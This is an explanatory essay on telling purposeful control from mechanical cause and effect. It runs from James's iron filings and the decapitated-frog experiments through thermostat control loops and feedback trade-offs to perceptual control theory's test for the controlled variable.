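# Telling Goal-Directed Control from Mechanical Cause and Effect by Introducing Disturbances

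## What did William James see in the filings and the lover?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that an organism or machine adjusts as circumstances change, so that it keeps reaching the same result. A purely mechanical process can look similar. A stone rolling downhill, for example, reaches the bottom about as reliably as a thirsty animal reaches the stream. One way to tell them apart is to block the route or disturb the result, and see whether the behaviour changes to bring about the same result anyway. Psychologists have turned this into a formal test using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats and autopilots. The American psychologist and philosopher William James had already set out the basic idea in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), and writers on purpose and control still quote his example.

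James begins with iron filings on a table. When a magnet is brought near, they fly through the air and stick to it, and he remarks that someone who knew no physics might attribute this to love. But if a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card and stay there, even though a short detour around its edge would bring them to the magnet. Air bubbles behave similarly. When blown through a tube into the bottom of a pail of water, they rise to the surface and join the air. If a jar full of water is inverted over the pail, they rise and lodge under the jar's bottom, although a slight sideways drift at the start, or a short descent to the rim afterwards, would have set them free.

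With nothing in his way, Romeo moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings move towards the magnet, so an onlooker could not tell the two cases apart from that alone. If a wall is built between the lovers, Romeo climbs over it or finds another way to her instead of staying pressed against it. James then replaces the bubbles with a live frog, which needs air and swims straight up. Under an inverted jar, the frog stops pushing at the roof, explores, goes back down, and finds its way round the brim to the surface. It has to move away from the air to reach it, which the bubbles never do.

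With the filings, James writes, "the path is fixed", and whether it leads to the magnet is a matter of luck. Romeo's goal stays the same, but he can change his path as often as he needs to. More generally, James says that changing the starting conditions for lifeless matter changes the outcome each time, whereas an intelligent agent changes its activity and reaches the same outcome. A single undisturbed run therefore can't distinguish the two, and somebody has to change the conditions and compare the results.

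From this James concluded that pursuing future ends, and choosing means to them, is "the mark and criterion of the presence of mentality" in a phenomenon. He thought everyone already used this test, and that we call sticks and stones senseless because they move only when something pushes them, and then "indifferently and with no sign of choice". He put the test to a fairly modest use, limiting the subject matter of his book to actions that a creature performs for an end and with a choice of means, because only those were "indubitable expressions of Mind". The word "indubitable" leaves room for minds that don't show themselves in this way.

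### The headless frogs

Physiologists had been arguing over this test, which they ran mostly on frogs, for nearly forty years before James wrote. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) traces the argument to experiments that the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published in 1853. A frog can survive for some time without its brain. Pflüger cut off the head, but later experimenters more often "pithed" the frog, destroying the brain with a needle and leaving the spinal cord largely intact. The experimenter hangs the frog from a hook and touches its thigh with paper soaked in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with a foot. The experimenter rinses the frog, waits five minutes, amputates that foot and applies the acid again. Typically the frog now wipes with the other foot or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface.

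Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own. His ally, the English critic and philosopher George Henry Lewes, preferred to speak of sensation and volition. As James explains their reasoning, if acid on the right knee simply set off the right leg, as a trigger fires its own barrel of a shotgun, then after the amputation the stump would wave in the air and the left leg would stay still. Pulling the right trigger on an empty barrel does not fire the left one. But if the leg moved in order to get rid of the acid, failure would be a reason to try something else.

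The behaviour was less uniform than the argument implies. James concedes that the stump sometimes just waves about. In his second chapter he says only that "many frogs" make some useless movements with the stump, pause "as if for deliberation", and then bring the other foot across. The shotgun comparison also rules out only the simplest sort of machine. Wiring with no purpose could give the same result if the acid kept burning and the excitation eventually spread to the other leg.

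In 1869 the physiologist Friedrich Goltz reported a result closer to James's example of the jar. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain, would rise through water, meet a glass bell inverted over it, and often go back down and come out from under the rim. Klein describes another experiment, in which Goltz irritated the hind legs of such a frog. It hopped towards a distant window and went round a barrier in its way. When Goltz moved the barrier to block that route as well, the frog found another. He also sewed up one leg of a frog and laid the animal on its back. It still turned over, using movements quite unlike the usual ones.

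How much brain these animals had left matters. Klein calls the frog that escapes from the jar brainless, but on James's account Goltz had removed only the hemispheres and attributed the escape to the optic lobes and cerebellum, which remained. A frog with only its spinal cord cannot swim and does not turn over when placed on its back, so it would not escape from a jar. Wiping requires less of the nervous system. William Rutherford reported in 1871 that frogs still switched feet after he had severed the spinal cord from the whole brain.

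Philosophers and scientists disagreed about whether any of this showed a mind at work. The philosopher Rudolph Lotze answered Pflüger that the nervous system might have learned these movements before the operation and now merely repeated them. A further experiment makes that harder to believe. If a pithed frog is laid on its back with one leg held straight up and acid is put on that leg, the frog raises the other leg to the same odd position to wipe it, a movement few frogs can have practised. Lewes argued that he could find any chosen outward sign of sensation and will in a headless frog, so either the headless frog has them or there is no reason to credit them to a whole one. T. H. Huxley, the English biologist, accepted in 1874 that the pithed frog behaves purposively, but he argued that purposive behaviour does not prove consciousness, and that consciousness has no more effect on what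 the body does than a steam-whistle has on the locomotive.

James thought that such arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity", and Klein agrees. By then the parties largely agreed about what the frogs did but disagreed over whether that behavior was a sign of consciousness, and more experiments on frogs would not help settle this. According to Klein, the mechanists won without a deciding experiment, because research that looked for reflexes prospered. By 1911 the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon could give students directions for Pflüger's experiment and add, with hardly any argument, that "purposive movements are not necessarily intended movements".

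### James's doubts about his own test

James anticipated much of this problem. He warned that an action may serve an animal well and still be the blind result of forces from behind. Plants grow and move to their own advantage, and digestion is extremely useful, yet most people attribute both to automatic mechanism, so usefulness is too weak a sign of purpose. The physiologist, he says, wants to see the useful result stay the same after a change in the machinery that produces it. This extends the method of the card and the wall from changing a creature's surroundings to changing its body, as with the amputated foot and the sewn-up leg.

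Even so, the criterion covers reflexes as well as voluntary acts. James imagines himself walking into a railway station as the conductor calls "All aboard!" His heart stops briefly, then races, and he starts to run. If he stumbles, his hands fly out to break the fall; if a cinder gets into his eye, the lid shuts and tears wash it out. Shutting the eye is a pure reflex, running is voluntary, and putting out the hands is somewhere in between. All of these acts suit the circumstances, so an observer who cannot perceive his consciousness "might be wholly at a loss" to tell which are voluntary. James admits that they all seem intelligent when judged by the choice of proper means to a supposed end.

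A few pages later, James describes a frog that has lost only its hemispheres. If something forces it forward, it will jump over an obstacle between it and the light or swerve to one side. James calls this frog "an extremely complex machine", even though it looks like it is varying its means to an end, because it "seems to contain no incalculable element". The right stimulus produces the response, much as pulling out an organ stop produces a note. The intact frog is different because nobody can foretell quite what it will do. James is therefore using two standards, getting round obstacles and being unpredictable, which give different answers here. *Consciousness Is Motor* (Klein, 2025) suggests what he may have had in mind. On this reading, James took consciousness to give an animal a capacity for evaluation, and cited as evidence that vertebrates without hemispheres are worse at weighing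 different available means to a goal. Putting a wall or a jar in an animal's way is too coarse a test to show that difference.

### How can an end that lies in the future act now?

James took it as settled that purposes have no place in physics. The end of a filing's path doesn't pull it forward. Something pushes the filing from behind, and the end is merely where it stops. James explained Romeo's behavior in half a sentence, saying that in intelligent agents "the idea of the yet unrealized end" combines with the circumstances to determine what they do.

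The psychologist Richard Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, says that James did not understand how such behaviour was possible, because a future event, the goal, seems to cause the present actions that lead to it. This is a little unfair to James, since Romeo already has the idea of the kiss, and that idea can affect what he does now without reversing the order of cause and effect. But James does not explain how the idea produces the right actions. Romeo's wish to be near Juliet has to lead him to particular footholds on a particular wall, and a different wall would require different footholds. If the idea only triggered a stored sequence of movements, he would be little better off than the filings.

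The difficulty was partly a lack of examples. James cites the German philosopher Otto Liebmann, who argued that no clockwork could notice it was running too slow and try to correct itself, since a bad clock obeys the laws of mechanics exactly as well as a good one. Cruise control, now common in cars, does something of the sort. As Gary Cziko describes it in *Without Miracles*, it senses the car's speed, feeds the engine more fuel when a hill slows the car down, and cuts the fuel on the far side. Liebmann also had in mind a man who says that twice four are two and at once knows he has made a mistake. Cruise control does much less than that, but it corrects a departure from a standard by ordinary mechanical means.

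Most psychologists, meanwhile, gave up on explaining behaviour by purpose. In *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, a chapter of his later book *The Things We Do*, Cziko describes how the behaviourists explained what animals do by stimuli, responses and reinforcement. Edward Tolman was the main exception. His student D. A. Macfarlane taught rats to swim through a maze for food, then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. After a single run the rats did as well as before, with quite different movements. Tolman saw that this was more or less James's fixed end and varying means, but he never produced a working model of it. According to Cziko, engineers supplied one in the 1930s, when they began to build machines that could replace a purposeful human operator.

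A thermostat is the simplest example, and it illustrates most of the terms. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, which is the *reference value*. The thermostat senses the surrounding air, and its internal signal for the temperature is its *perception*, a word that control theorists use without implying awareness. The difference between the reference value and the perception is the *error*. When the room is too cold, the error turns on the heating, which is the system's *action*, and the warmth reduces the error. Engineers call this *negative feedback*. If someone opens a window or a dozen guests arrive, that is a *disturbance*, an influence other than the system's own action that would change the temperature if nothing opposed it. The heating runs more or less in response, and the temperature stays near 20. The temperature is the *controlled variable*, and *control* means keeping it near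 the reference value by actions that cancel the effect of disturbances.

The device compares its dial setting with a reading, and both exist in the present, so nothing has to act from the future. In a 2008 talk, *Doing Research on Purpose*, Marken describes the reference value as a "present time representation" of the intended end and concludes that what James saw as purposeful behaviour was control. Cziko likewise finds James's variable path and fixed goal in control systems, from thermostats to more complex ones. Both men work within perceptual control theory, William T. Powers's theory that organisms act to keep their perceptions at reference values. On their account, Romeo controls his distance from Juliet, with a reference value of "near", and climbs and dodges as needed.

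James's example does not fit control perfectly. Marken counts the wall as a disturbance, but it is better described as an *obstacle*, because it blocks Romeo's path without moving him any farther from Juliet. A device that can correct for an open window might be unable to get around a wall. James also wanted a criterion of mentality that put Romeo and the frog on one side and sticks, stones and filings on the other. If he was describing control, the thermostat belongs with Romeo, and James would presumably have objected.

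## How does a control loop hold a variable steady against disturbances?

The thermostat can also control a heater that runs at any level instead of only on or off. The perception goes to a comparator, which can be a very simple circuit, and the resulting error sets the heater's level. The heater warms the same air the sensor measures. Sunshine or an open window also changes the temperature of that air, and the sensor registers only the combined effect.

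These steps happen at the same time, with the error changing the heating while the heating changes the error. The direction of the effect matters because more heat has to make the error smaller. If an electrician swapped two wires so that a cold room turned the heater down, the loop would have all the same parts but would drive the temperature away from 20 degrees until the heater reached its limit.

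### The loop in two equations

Marken writes the loop as a pair of equations, the first for the system and the second for its surroundings:

o = G(r − p)

p = o + d

Here r is the reference value, p the perception, o the action, d the disturbance and G the gain. For the room, let d be the temperature outdoors and let o be the number of degrees by which the heating raises the room above it. Each degree of error then produces G degrees of heating, and the room is as warm as the outdoors plus whatever the heating adds. (This assumes a sensor that reads the temperature correctly.)

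Since p depends on o and o depends on p, the two equations need a joint solution. Putting the first into the second gives p = G(r − p) + d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + G) = Gr + d, and so

p = (Gr + d)/(1 + G)

Putting this back into the first equation gives

o = G(r − d)/(1 + G)

Suppose the dial is at 20 degrees, the gain is 50 and it is 0 degrees outside. The room temperature p is then 1000/51, or 19.61 degrees. If the temperature outside drops to −10 overnight, the heating rises from 19.61 to 29.41 degrees, and p falls by only 0.2 degrees, to 990/51, or 19.41. A heater set to add a fixed 20 degrees would start the room at exactly 20, slightly closer to the dial setting than the thermostat does, but the room would then cool to 10.

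The disturbance has little effect because the formula divides it by 1 + G, which is 51 here. As G grows, p gets closer to r and o gets closer to r − d, so the action rises by almost as much as the disturbance falls. A loop with low gain does much worse. With a gain of 9, the room goes from 18 degrees to 17, and with a gain of 1, it goes from 10 to 5.

This loop does not measure the outdoor temperature. Cziko makes the same point about cruise control in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, another chapter of *The Things We Do*. A hill, a headwind, a heavy trailer, a leaking tyre or a fouled spark plug can each slow the car. The device cannot detect any of these, but sensing the car's speed is enough to hold it steady.

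The formulas describe only where the loop settles. Treating them as a sequence of steps gives absurd results. When the cold arrives, the room would drop to 9.61 degrees, the error would be 10.39, and a gain of 50 would produce about 520 degrees of heating. On the next pass the room would be at 510 degrees, and the error would produce an even more absurd amount of cooling. A real heater builds up gradually, and the error shrinks as it does, so the heating levels off at 29.41. This is why Marken says that a loop with a high gain must respond slowly to work properly.

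Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, defends leaving out these dynamics by comparison with a lever. Physicists treat the two ends of a lever as moving at the same instant. A real lever flexes, and will bounce off its support if jerked, but the simplification does no harm at moderate speeds. Similarly, the formulas hold for disturbances that change slowly compared with the time the loop takes to settle. Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, the earlier paper that founded his theory, are franker about assuming stability. If they had to design a many-layered system that neither oscillated nor locked up, they write, "we would give up right here". They assumed stability because they were describing people, who are normally stable already. That seems fair for a theory of what a working system does, but it leaves much unexplained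 about how such a system develops.

### What a particle lacks

By Newton's second law, F = ma, the force on a free particle determines its acceleration, and the particle's position does not affect the force. Suppose a one-kilogram particle is drifting through empty space when a steady force of one newton starts to act on it. After t seconds it is t²/2 metres from where it would have been, or 50 metres after ten seconds. The equation has no term for a target position, and no opposing force builds up as the particle moves away.

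Psychologists had mostly written their laws in this one-way form. In a 1971 paper reprinted in *Living Control Systems* (1989), Powers writes the traditional law as R = g(S), meaning that an animal's response R depends on the stimulus S. But if the response also affects what the animal senses, the law becomes R = g(h(R, S)), where h stands for the physical surroundings, and R appears on both sides. An experimenter who plots responses against stimuli will still get a curve, but it will describe the animal and the apparatus together, and the experimenter may learn rather little about the animal from it.

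The loop also explains how a present idea of an end produces the right actions, which James's account of Romeo left out. The dial setting doesn't have to specify how much heat to supply. The same setting of 20 leads to 19.61 degrees of heating on one night and 29.41 on another, with no stored list of nights and heat levels. This works only if the action has a reliable effect on the error, as adding heat does in a cold room. Romeo couldn't get past a wall by pushing harder towards Juliet.

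### Removing the error that remains

The thermostat in the example never quite reaches 20 degrees because the heater runs only when there is an error. At a gain of 50, an error of 0.59 degrees produces 29.41 degrees of heating. As Powers and colleagues explain, whenever the surroundings resist the action, the loop comes to rest with just enough error to keep the action going.

A higher gain reduces this error but can make the system unstable. The textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives the example of a process that responds to its controller with some lag. When the reference value jumps by one unit, a gain of 1 leaves an error of 0.5, a gain of 2 leaves 0.33, and a gain of 5 leaves 0.17. As the gain rises, the output also oscillates more before settling, and at a gain of 8 the system becomes unstable. Operators of early controllers removed the error by hand, adding a fixed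 amount to the control action until the reading was correct, but this worked only until the disturbance changed.

The usual remedy is to make the action proportional to the accumulated error, so that the present error determines how fast the action changes. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, uses a very simple controller of this kind:

do/dt = k(r − p)

As long as the room is too cold, the heating keeps increasing. When the error reaches zero, the heating stays at the level it has reached, which is the level the weather requires. If d is constant, p changes at the same rate as o, so the error shrinks by the same fraction every minute. Suppose k is 0.1 per minute and the heating is adding 20 degrees when the temperature outside suddenly falls from 0 to −10. In this simplified room, the error starts at 10 degrees and falls to 3.7 after ten minutes and 0.5 after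 half an hour. It keeps shrinking towards zero as the heating approaches 30 degrees.

Åström and Murray give a more general proof. Suppose the system settles, so that both the action and the error stop changing. If the error settled at any value other than zero, it would keep adding to the accumulated total, so the action would keep changing, which contradicts the assumption. The error must therefore be zero. The proof holds even if the room or the heater is nonlinear or its properties change over time, but it assumes that the system settles, and an integrating controller can prevent that if k is too large.

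Engineers rely heavily on this method. Åström and Murray cite a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers used only the sum of a term for the present error and a term for the accumulated error. Biologists have found the same arrangement in living things, where they call the result perfect adaptation. Sometimes the accumulation happens in the surroundings. Without wind or current, a boat stays where the last stroke of the oars left it, so a rower who pulls in proportion to the remaining distance will eventually reach the target and need no further effort to stay there.

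### Delay and saturation

Suppose warmth from the heater takes five minutes to reach the sensor. During that time the controller keeps accumulating error and raising the heating, as though the heater had done nothing. Then the delayed heat arrives and the room becomes too warm. The overshoot is slight and dies away if k is small, but if k is too large, each swing is bigger than the last. Kennaway puts the limit for his controller at roughly one divided by the delay, which is 0.2 per minute here. A longer delay therefore means a slower correction, however powerful the heater is.

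Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, noticed something like this in people. They imagined a machine that steers towards a moving light, overshoots, turns back more strongly, and overshoots further on the other side. Similarly, a patient with damage to the cerebellum may sit still, but when he lifts a glass of water his hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, and the water spills. They suggested, on the evidence of this resemblance alone, that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

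A controller's action also has a maximum. If the heater can keep the room at most 25 degrees warmer than outside, then when it is −10 outside, the room is at 15, and each further degree of cold lowers the room temperature by one degree, as it would with a fixed heater. Åström and Murray describe the loop as broken in this condition, because the action no longer depends on the error.

Accumulated error can make a controller overshoot after a disturbance has pushed it to its limit. Åström and Murray simulate a car whose cruise control is holding it at 20 metres per second when it meets a six-degree hill. The throttle opens fully, which is barely enough, and the speed drops. The car returns to 20 metres per second about twenty seconds later, but by then so much error has accumulated that the throttle stays wide open. The car overshoots and needs another fifteen seconds to settle. Engineers call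 this windup, and they prevent it by holding down the accumulated error while the throttle is at its limit. On a four-degree hill, where the throttle stays within its range, the car never loses more than about 1.3 metres per second, even with the most sluggish settings Åström and Murray tried.

### Why a loop must amplify some disturbances

Even with plenty of power and a sensible value of k, a loop usually can't suppress every disturbance. How well it does depends on how fast the disturbance varies. Engineers describe this with the *sensitivity function*, S(ω). For a disturbance that rises and falls regularly at a frequency ω, S(ω) is how far the controlled variable swings divided by how far it would have swung with the action fixed. If S is 0.1, the loop has removed nine tenths of the effect, and if S is more than 1, the loop has made the swing larger. For the constant disturbance and the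 gain of 50 in the first example, S is 1/51.

In the room with the integrating controller, k is 0.1 per minute and the delay is five minutes. When the outside temperature swings by 10 degrees between day and night, the room's temperature swings by less than half a degree. But if people open and close a door in a pattern that repeats every twenty minutes, the room's temperature swings about 1.5 times as far as it would without the thermostat. An integrating controller's action lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error, which is five minutes here, and the delay adds five more. The extra heat therefore arrives half a cycle late, when the room is already at its warmest. Doubling k to 0.2 halves the remaining daily swing but raises the amplification of the twenty-minute swing from about 1.5 to about 2.8.

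The American engineer Hendrik Bode found a general law behind this trade-off. For a system that is stable without its controller,

∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative wherever the loop reduces disturbances and positive wherever it amplifies them, and the two areas have to balance. Control engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the surface down in one place raises it in another. Grauer (2025), in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, quotes a less comfortable image from the engineer Gunter Stein, who compared sensitivity to dirt, "stuff we don't want".

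According to Chen's *Principles of feedback design*, the integral is zero if the response around the loop falls off faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. With Kennaway's integrating controller and no delay, the response falls off exactly as 1/ω, so the law does not apply and the controller reduces disturbances at every frequency. A delay of any length brings the trade-off back. So does ordinary inertia in many machines, because a motor that supplies a force has to change a speed before it can change a position.

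If the controlled system is unstable on its own, the right-hand side of the equation is greater than zero, and amplification has to outweigh reduction. Grauer, who works at NASA, discusses the X-29, an experimental jet with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. At its design point, a small error in pitch would have grown nearly threefold every sixth of a second without the flight computer. The designers argued for years about which team's mistake kept the aircraft from meeting the military's safety margins. Stein later used Bode's integral to show that the margins were barely attainable by anyone. Grauer disputes how Stein chose his figure for the highest frequency at which the controls still work as intended. But in detailed models of the aircraft, the peak amplification under the normal flight computer rises with the instability, from 1.3 in slow flight to 2.7 at nine tenths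 of the speed of sound.

### Who sets the reference value?

Engineers had used negative feedback since the nineteenth century, but the proposal that it explained purpose was new in the 1940s. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the idea came out of war work by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to close the gap between a present state and an intended one. In their 1943 paper on the subject, Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth thought that purpose had been discredited mainly because people took it to require a cause that comes after its effect.

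Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) contains a diagram of a control loop in which an arrow labelled "input" enters from outside. This input is the reference value, which naturally comes from outside in a machine because a person sets it. Powers complains that the diagram misled a generation of life scientists, who took "input" to mean a stimulus to the senses. Sensory input enters the loop on the feedback path.

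Powers finds a related mistake in research on pilots and gunners. In a typical experiment, a person uses a handle to keep a moving cursor on a mark, and in the researcher's diagram the gap between cursor and mark is the error. But the person could choose to keep the cursor a little to one side, as a pilot who wants to lose altitude may hold the artificial horizon above its centre line. The gap would then be an error for the experimenter but not for the person, and the experimenter could only stop and persuade the person to aim for the mark. Powers concludes that the reference value was always in the person, and that this was hidden because the instructions led everyone to choose the same one.

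The theory Powers built on this idea goes back to 1960. He and his colleagues Clark and McFarland proposed that the reference value is a signal in the organism's nervous system, and that it usually comes from a higher-level control system. The higher system acts by setting reference values for the lower ones. On this view, the intention to lift a cup reaches the lower systems as a sensation to reproduce, not as a command to pull with a certain force. They supply whatever force is needed to reproduce it. If the higher system added its own force directly, the lower ones would cancel it as they would any other disturbance.

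This can't go on upwards for ever, so Powers and colleagues suppose that a separate system, present from birth or before, keeps certain bodily states at inherited reference values. When one of those states departs from its reference value, this system reorganises connections in the brain more or less at random, and the changes slow once the error shrinks. The first part of their paper is mostly a design for such an organism, with little evidence that real nervous systems follow it. Powers developed the design in a 1973 book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, and it became known as perceptual control theory.

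A control loop holds its sensor's reading steady, so an error in the sensor shifts the variable itself. A thermostat that hangs over a radiator and reads two degrees too high will keep its reading near 20 degrees and the room near 18. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020) lists a version of this problem among the drawbacks of feedback, which carries measurement errors into the system. Powers made the control of sensed values the centre of his psychology, and the title of his book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, states it literally. He reasoned that an organism can only control the world as its senses present it.

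Moving the reference value inside the organism leaves the equations unchanged but changes what a researcher should look for. Marken contrasts the study of pilots, which took the goal as given and measured how people turned errors into movements, with perceptual control theory, which tries to find out what people are perceiving and at what value they keep it. The difference matters when someone's reference value changes and nothing outside has. Cziko's driver may speed up just as the speed limit drops, perhaps to annoy a passenger who has asked him to slow down. A researcher can infer his reference value only from the speed he keeps returning to when something pushes the car away from it.

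## How is a disturbance used to find what a system controls?

A researcher who infers a driver's reference value from the speed he keeps returning to assumes that the driver is controlling his speed. The driver might instead be keeping a fixed distance from the car in front, or the engine at a pitch he likes. In steady traffic on a level road, these would all look the same. Perceptual control theorists try to settle such questions with the *test for the controlled variable*, which Powers described in his 1973 book. The tester disturbs a variable and checks whether the system's actions prevent the change that would otherwise follow.

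### The procedure

Marken and the psychologist Philip Runkel have each set out the test as a list of steps, and their lists come to much the same thing:

1. Guess which variable the system controls, preferably one that the tester can measure.
2. Work out how a particular disturbance would change that variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance, and measure the variable while the disturbance is acting.
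4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the variable changes about as much as predicted, reject the guess or refine it, and start again.
5. If the variable changes much less than predicted, try a different disturbance. Accept the guess, provisionally, once the variable has held steady against several.

Unlike most psychology experiments, this test succeeds when a change does not have its expected effect. But the effect can also be missing because the object is hard to move, as when someone leans on a heavy wardrobe. The tester therefore has to show that the system's own actions cancelled the disturbance. With a thermostat, this means measuring the heating as well as the temperature, and finding that the heating rose by about enough to offset the heat lost through the open window. If someone then cuts the power to the heater, the room should cool as predicted.

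The tester also has to check that the system senses the variable, since a system can't control a variable it doesn't sense. In one of Powers's experiments, people used a handle to hold one of four moving cursors steady on a screen. They lost control of that cursor when he covered it with a strip of cardboard, but not when he covered any of the others.

To find what a system controls, a tester has to measure the variable it may be controlling, as well as the system's response. Some critics have argued that warming the air near a thermostat and watching the furnace turn down is enough to show that the thermostat controls temperature. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, replies that a device controlling humidity would respond the same way. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, so a device that used a furnace to keep humidity constant would also turn the furnace down. To tell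 the two devices apart, the tester has to see whether the temperature or the humidity stays constant.

### Area or perimeter?

Marken's 2008 talk gives an example in which two guesses about what a person is controlling are hard to separate. The person has to keep the size of a rectangle on a screen constant. A disturbance changes the width, and the person can change only the height. "Size" could mean the area, which is width times height, or the perimeter, which is twice their sum.

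Suppose the rectangle starts at 6 by 6, with an area of 36 and a perimeter of 24, and the disturbance stretches the width to 9. If the person did nothing, the area would rise to 54 and the perimeter to 30. Someone controlling area reduces the height to 4, which keeps the area at 36 and lets the perimeter rise to 26. Someone controlling perimeter reduces the height to 3, which keeps the perimeter at 24 and lets the area fall to 27.

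A tester who considered only perimeter could easily misjudge what the first person is controlling. The perimeter rose by 2 instead of the expected 6, and that two-thirds shortfall could pass for slightly clumsy control of perimeter. Marken warns about this case in *Control of Size* and recommends trying several definitions of the variable and choosing the one that stays most stable.

Smaller disturbances make it harder to tell what a person is controlling. If the width goes only from 6 to 6.5, the person controlling area sets the height to 5.54 and the person controlling perimeter sets it to 5.5, and few people have a hand steady enough for the difference to show. A single large disturbance may not be enough either. A height of 4 at a width of 9 also fits someone who keeps the width plus one and a half times the height at 15. That would be a strange thing to control, but the result doesn't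 rule it out. Stretching the width to 12 would separate the possibilities, because the height would then be 3 for someone controlling area, 2 for someone controlling the strange quantity, and 0 for someone controlling perimeter.

It also helps to disturb something that the first guess left out. In MindReadings' *Just Following Instructions*, an online demonstration by Marken, the user tries to keep a coloured disk the same size while the computer disturbs it. Six grey disks surround the coloured one. While the grey disks stay constant, the user cancels most of the disturbance and seems to be controlling the size of the coloured disk. In Marken's example run, when the grey disks start to grow and shrink, the coloured disk grows and shrinks with them, and control of its size becomes nearly three times less accurate. Marken concludes that the user was controlling the disk's size relative to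 its surroundings all along.

### The coin game

Powers also turned the test into a game for two people. *More Mind Readings* (Marken, 2001) recommends it as a way to learn how varied controlled variables can be. The subject arranges four coins on a table to satisfy a secret condition, which the experimenter has to discover without asking. The experimenter changes the coins. If the change breaks the condition, the subject corrects it, and if not, the subject says "no error". The experimenter has finished when he can make three changes that the subject will correct and three that the subject will leave alone.

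Suppose the subject is keeping two coins heads up and two tails up. The experimenter expects a spatial pattern, so he slides a coin across the table, and the subject says "no error". He gets the same answer when he spreads the coins out, lines them up and stacks them. Marken says that experimenters find this puzzling and frustrating until they think of something other than position. When the experimenter turns over a tail, the subject may restore two heads and two tails by turning over one of the other heads. This suggests that it doesn't matter which coins show heads, because a subject who cared about particular coins would have turned the same one back.

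Three changes of each kind don't guarantee the right answer. If the experimenter makes them only by turning over single coins and sliding others about, the subject would react the same way whether the condition was two heads or an even number of heads. Turning over both tails would distinguish the two conditions, because it would leave four heads, which is an even number but not two.

### Measuring stability

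With coins, the subject either corrects the change or doesn't. In most experiments control is a matter of degree, and Powers's 1978 paper measures it with a *stability factor*. It compares how much a variable actually varied with how much it would have varied if the person's actions had been unrelated to the disturbance:

S = 1 − √(V_exp/V_obs)

V_obs is the observed variance of the variable (its average squared distance from the mean), and V_exp is the expected variance. The variances of unrelated influences add, so for a cursor whose position is the sum of a handle's effect and a disturbance, V_exp is the variance of the handle's effect plus the variance of the disturbance.

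Suppose each of these has a variance of 50 square millimetres, so V_exp is 100. If the cursor's actual variance, V_obs, is only 4, S is 1 − √25, or −4, which means the cursor strayed a fifth as far as expected. If the handle had moved just as much but independently of the disturbance, V_obs would also have been about 100 and S about zero. A positive S means that the person's actions made the cursor less stable.

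In Powers's experiment with four cursors, the handle moved all of them by the same amount, two in one direction and two in the other, and each cursor had its own random disturbance. He asked people to hold one cursor of their choice steady. The chosen cursor typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored between +1 and −1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. All four cursors were visible and the handle affected them equally, so the apparatus could not have determined which one stayed still.

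### Intended and accidental movement

In 1983, Marken reported a harder case than holding a cursor still, in which people kept moving the thing they were controlling. A joystick moved a small square and a small diamond on a screen in the same direction, while a separate slow, random disturbance acted on each. The person was asked to move one symbol back and forth in any way they liked, which unintentionally moved the other too. At random times during a ten-minute run, a tone signaled the person to switch to the other symbol.

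Marken could not tell from the movements which symbol the person meant to move, so he had a computer continuously calculate the stability of the square from the latest 240 samples. He used the plain ratio V_exp/V_obs, where 1 means no control and higher values mean more control. He set the threshold for control at 1.2 and calculated that an uncontrolled square would exceed it 5% of the time.

He tested two people, and the ratio rose and fell for both as they switched between moving the square and moving the diamond. For one person, the ratios at the end of each period were 1.86, 2.01, 1.96 and 1.62 for the square and 1.14, 0.96 and 0.73 for the diamond. The other person's were closer together, at 1.43, 1.20, 1.33 and 1.23 for the square and 0.96, 0.86 and 1.13 for the diamond. In a control run, somebody moved the joystick without looking at the screen, and the alternation disappeared. One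 of the seven readings in that run was 1.26, above the threshold, which is not very surprising when each reading has a 5% chance of exceeding it by luck. The regular alternation is therefore better evidence than any single reading.

These ratios are much smaller than those in Powers's experiment, where an S of −4 to −9 corresponds to a ratio of 25 to 100. The people in Marken's experiment were constantly changing their reference value, and the stability measure counts intended movement as instability. In a related experiment with five objects on the screen, Marken identified the one being moved intentionally by finding the object whose position correlated least with its own disturbance. This works because a person's changes of mind are unlikely to match a random disturbance for long. MindReadings' *The Test for the Controlled Variable* lets visitors try something similar, in which a computer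 works out which of three characters they are moving on purpose.

### What makes a disturbance fair

A badly chosen disturbance can hide the fact that a system is controlling a variable. The disturbance has to influence the variable without fixing its value. In Powers's experiments, the computer added the disturbance to the effect of the handle, so the person could always cancel it. If the computer had set the cursor's position regardless of the handle, the person's score would have been the same whether or not they tried to control the cursor. In the rectangle example, the disturbance does fix the width. This is fair for testing whether the person controls area or perimeter, because both still depend on the height, but it can't show whether the person wanted to control the width.

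The system must also be able to oppose the disturbance. A heater already at full power can't respond to more cold, and some systems can oppose disturbances in only one direction. A thermostat connected to a heater can respond to strong sunshine only by turning the heating off, so a tester who only warmed the room might conclude that it didn't control temperature.

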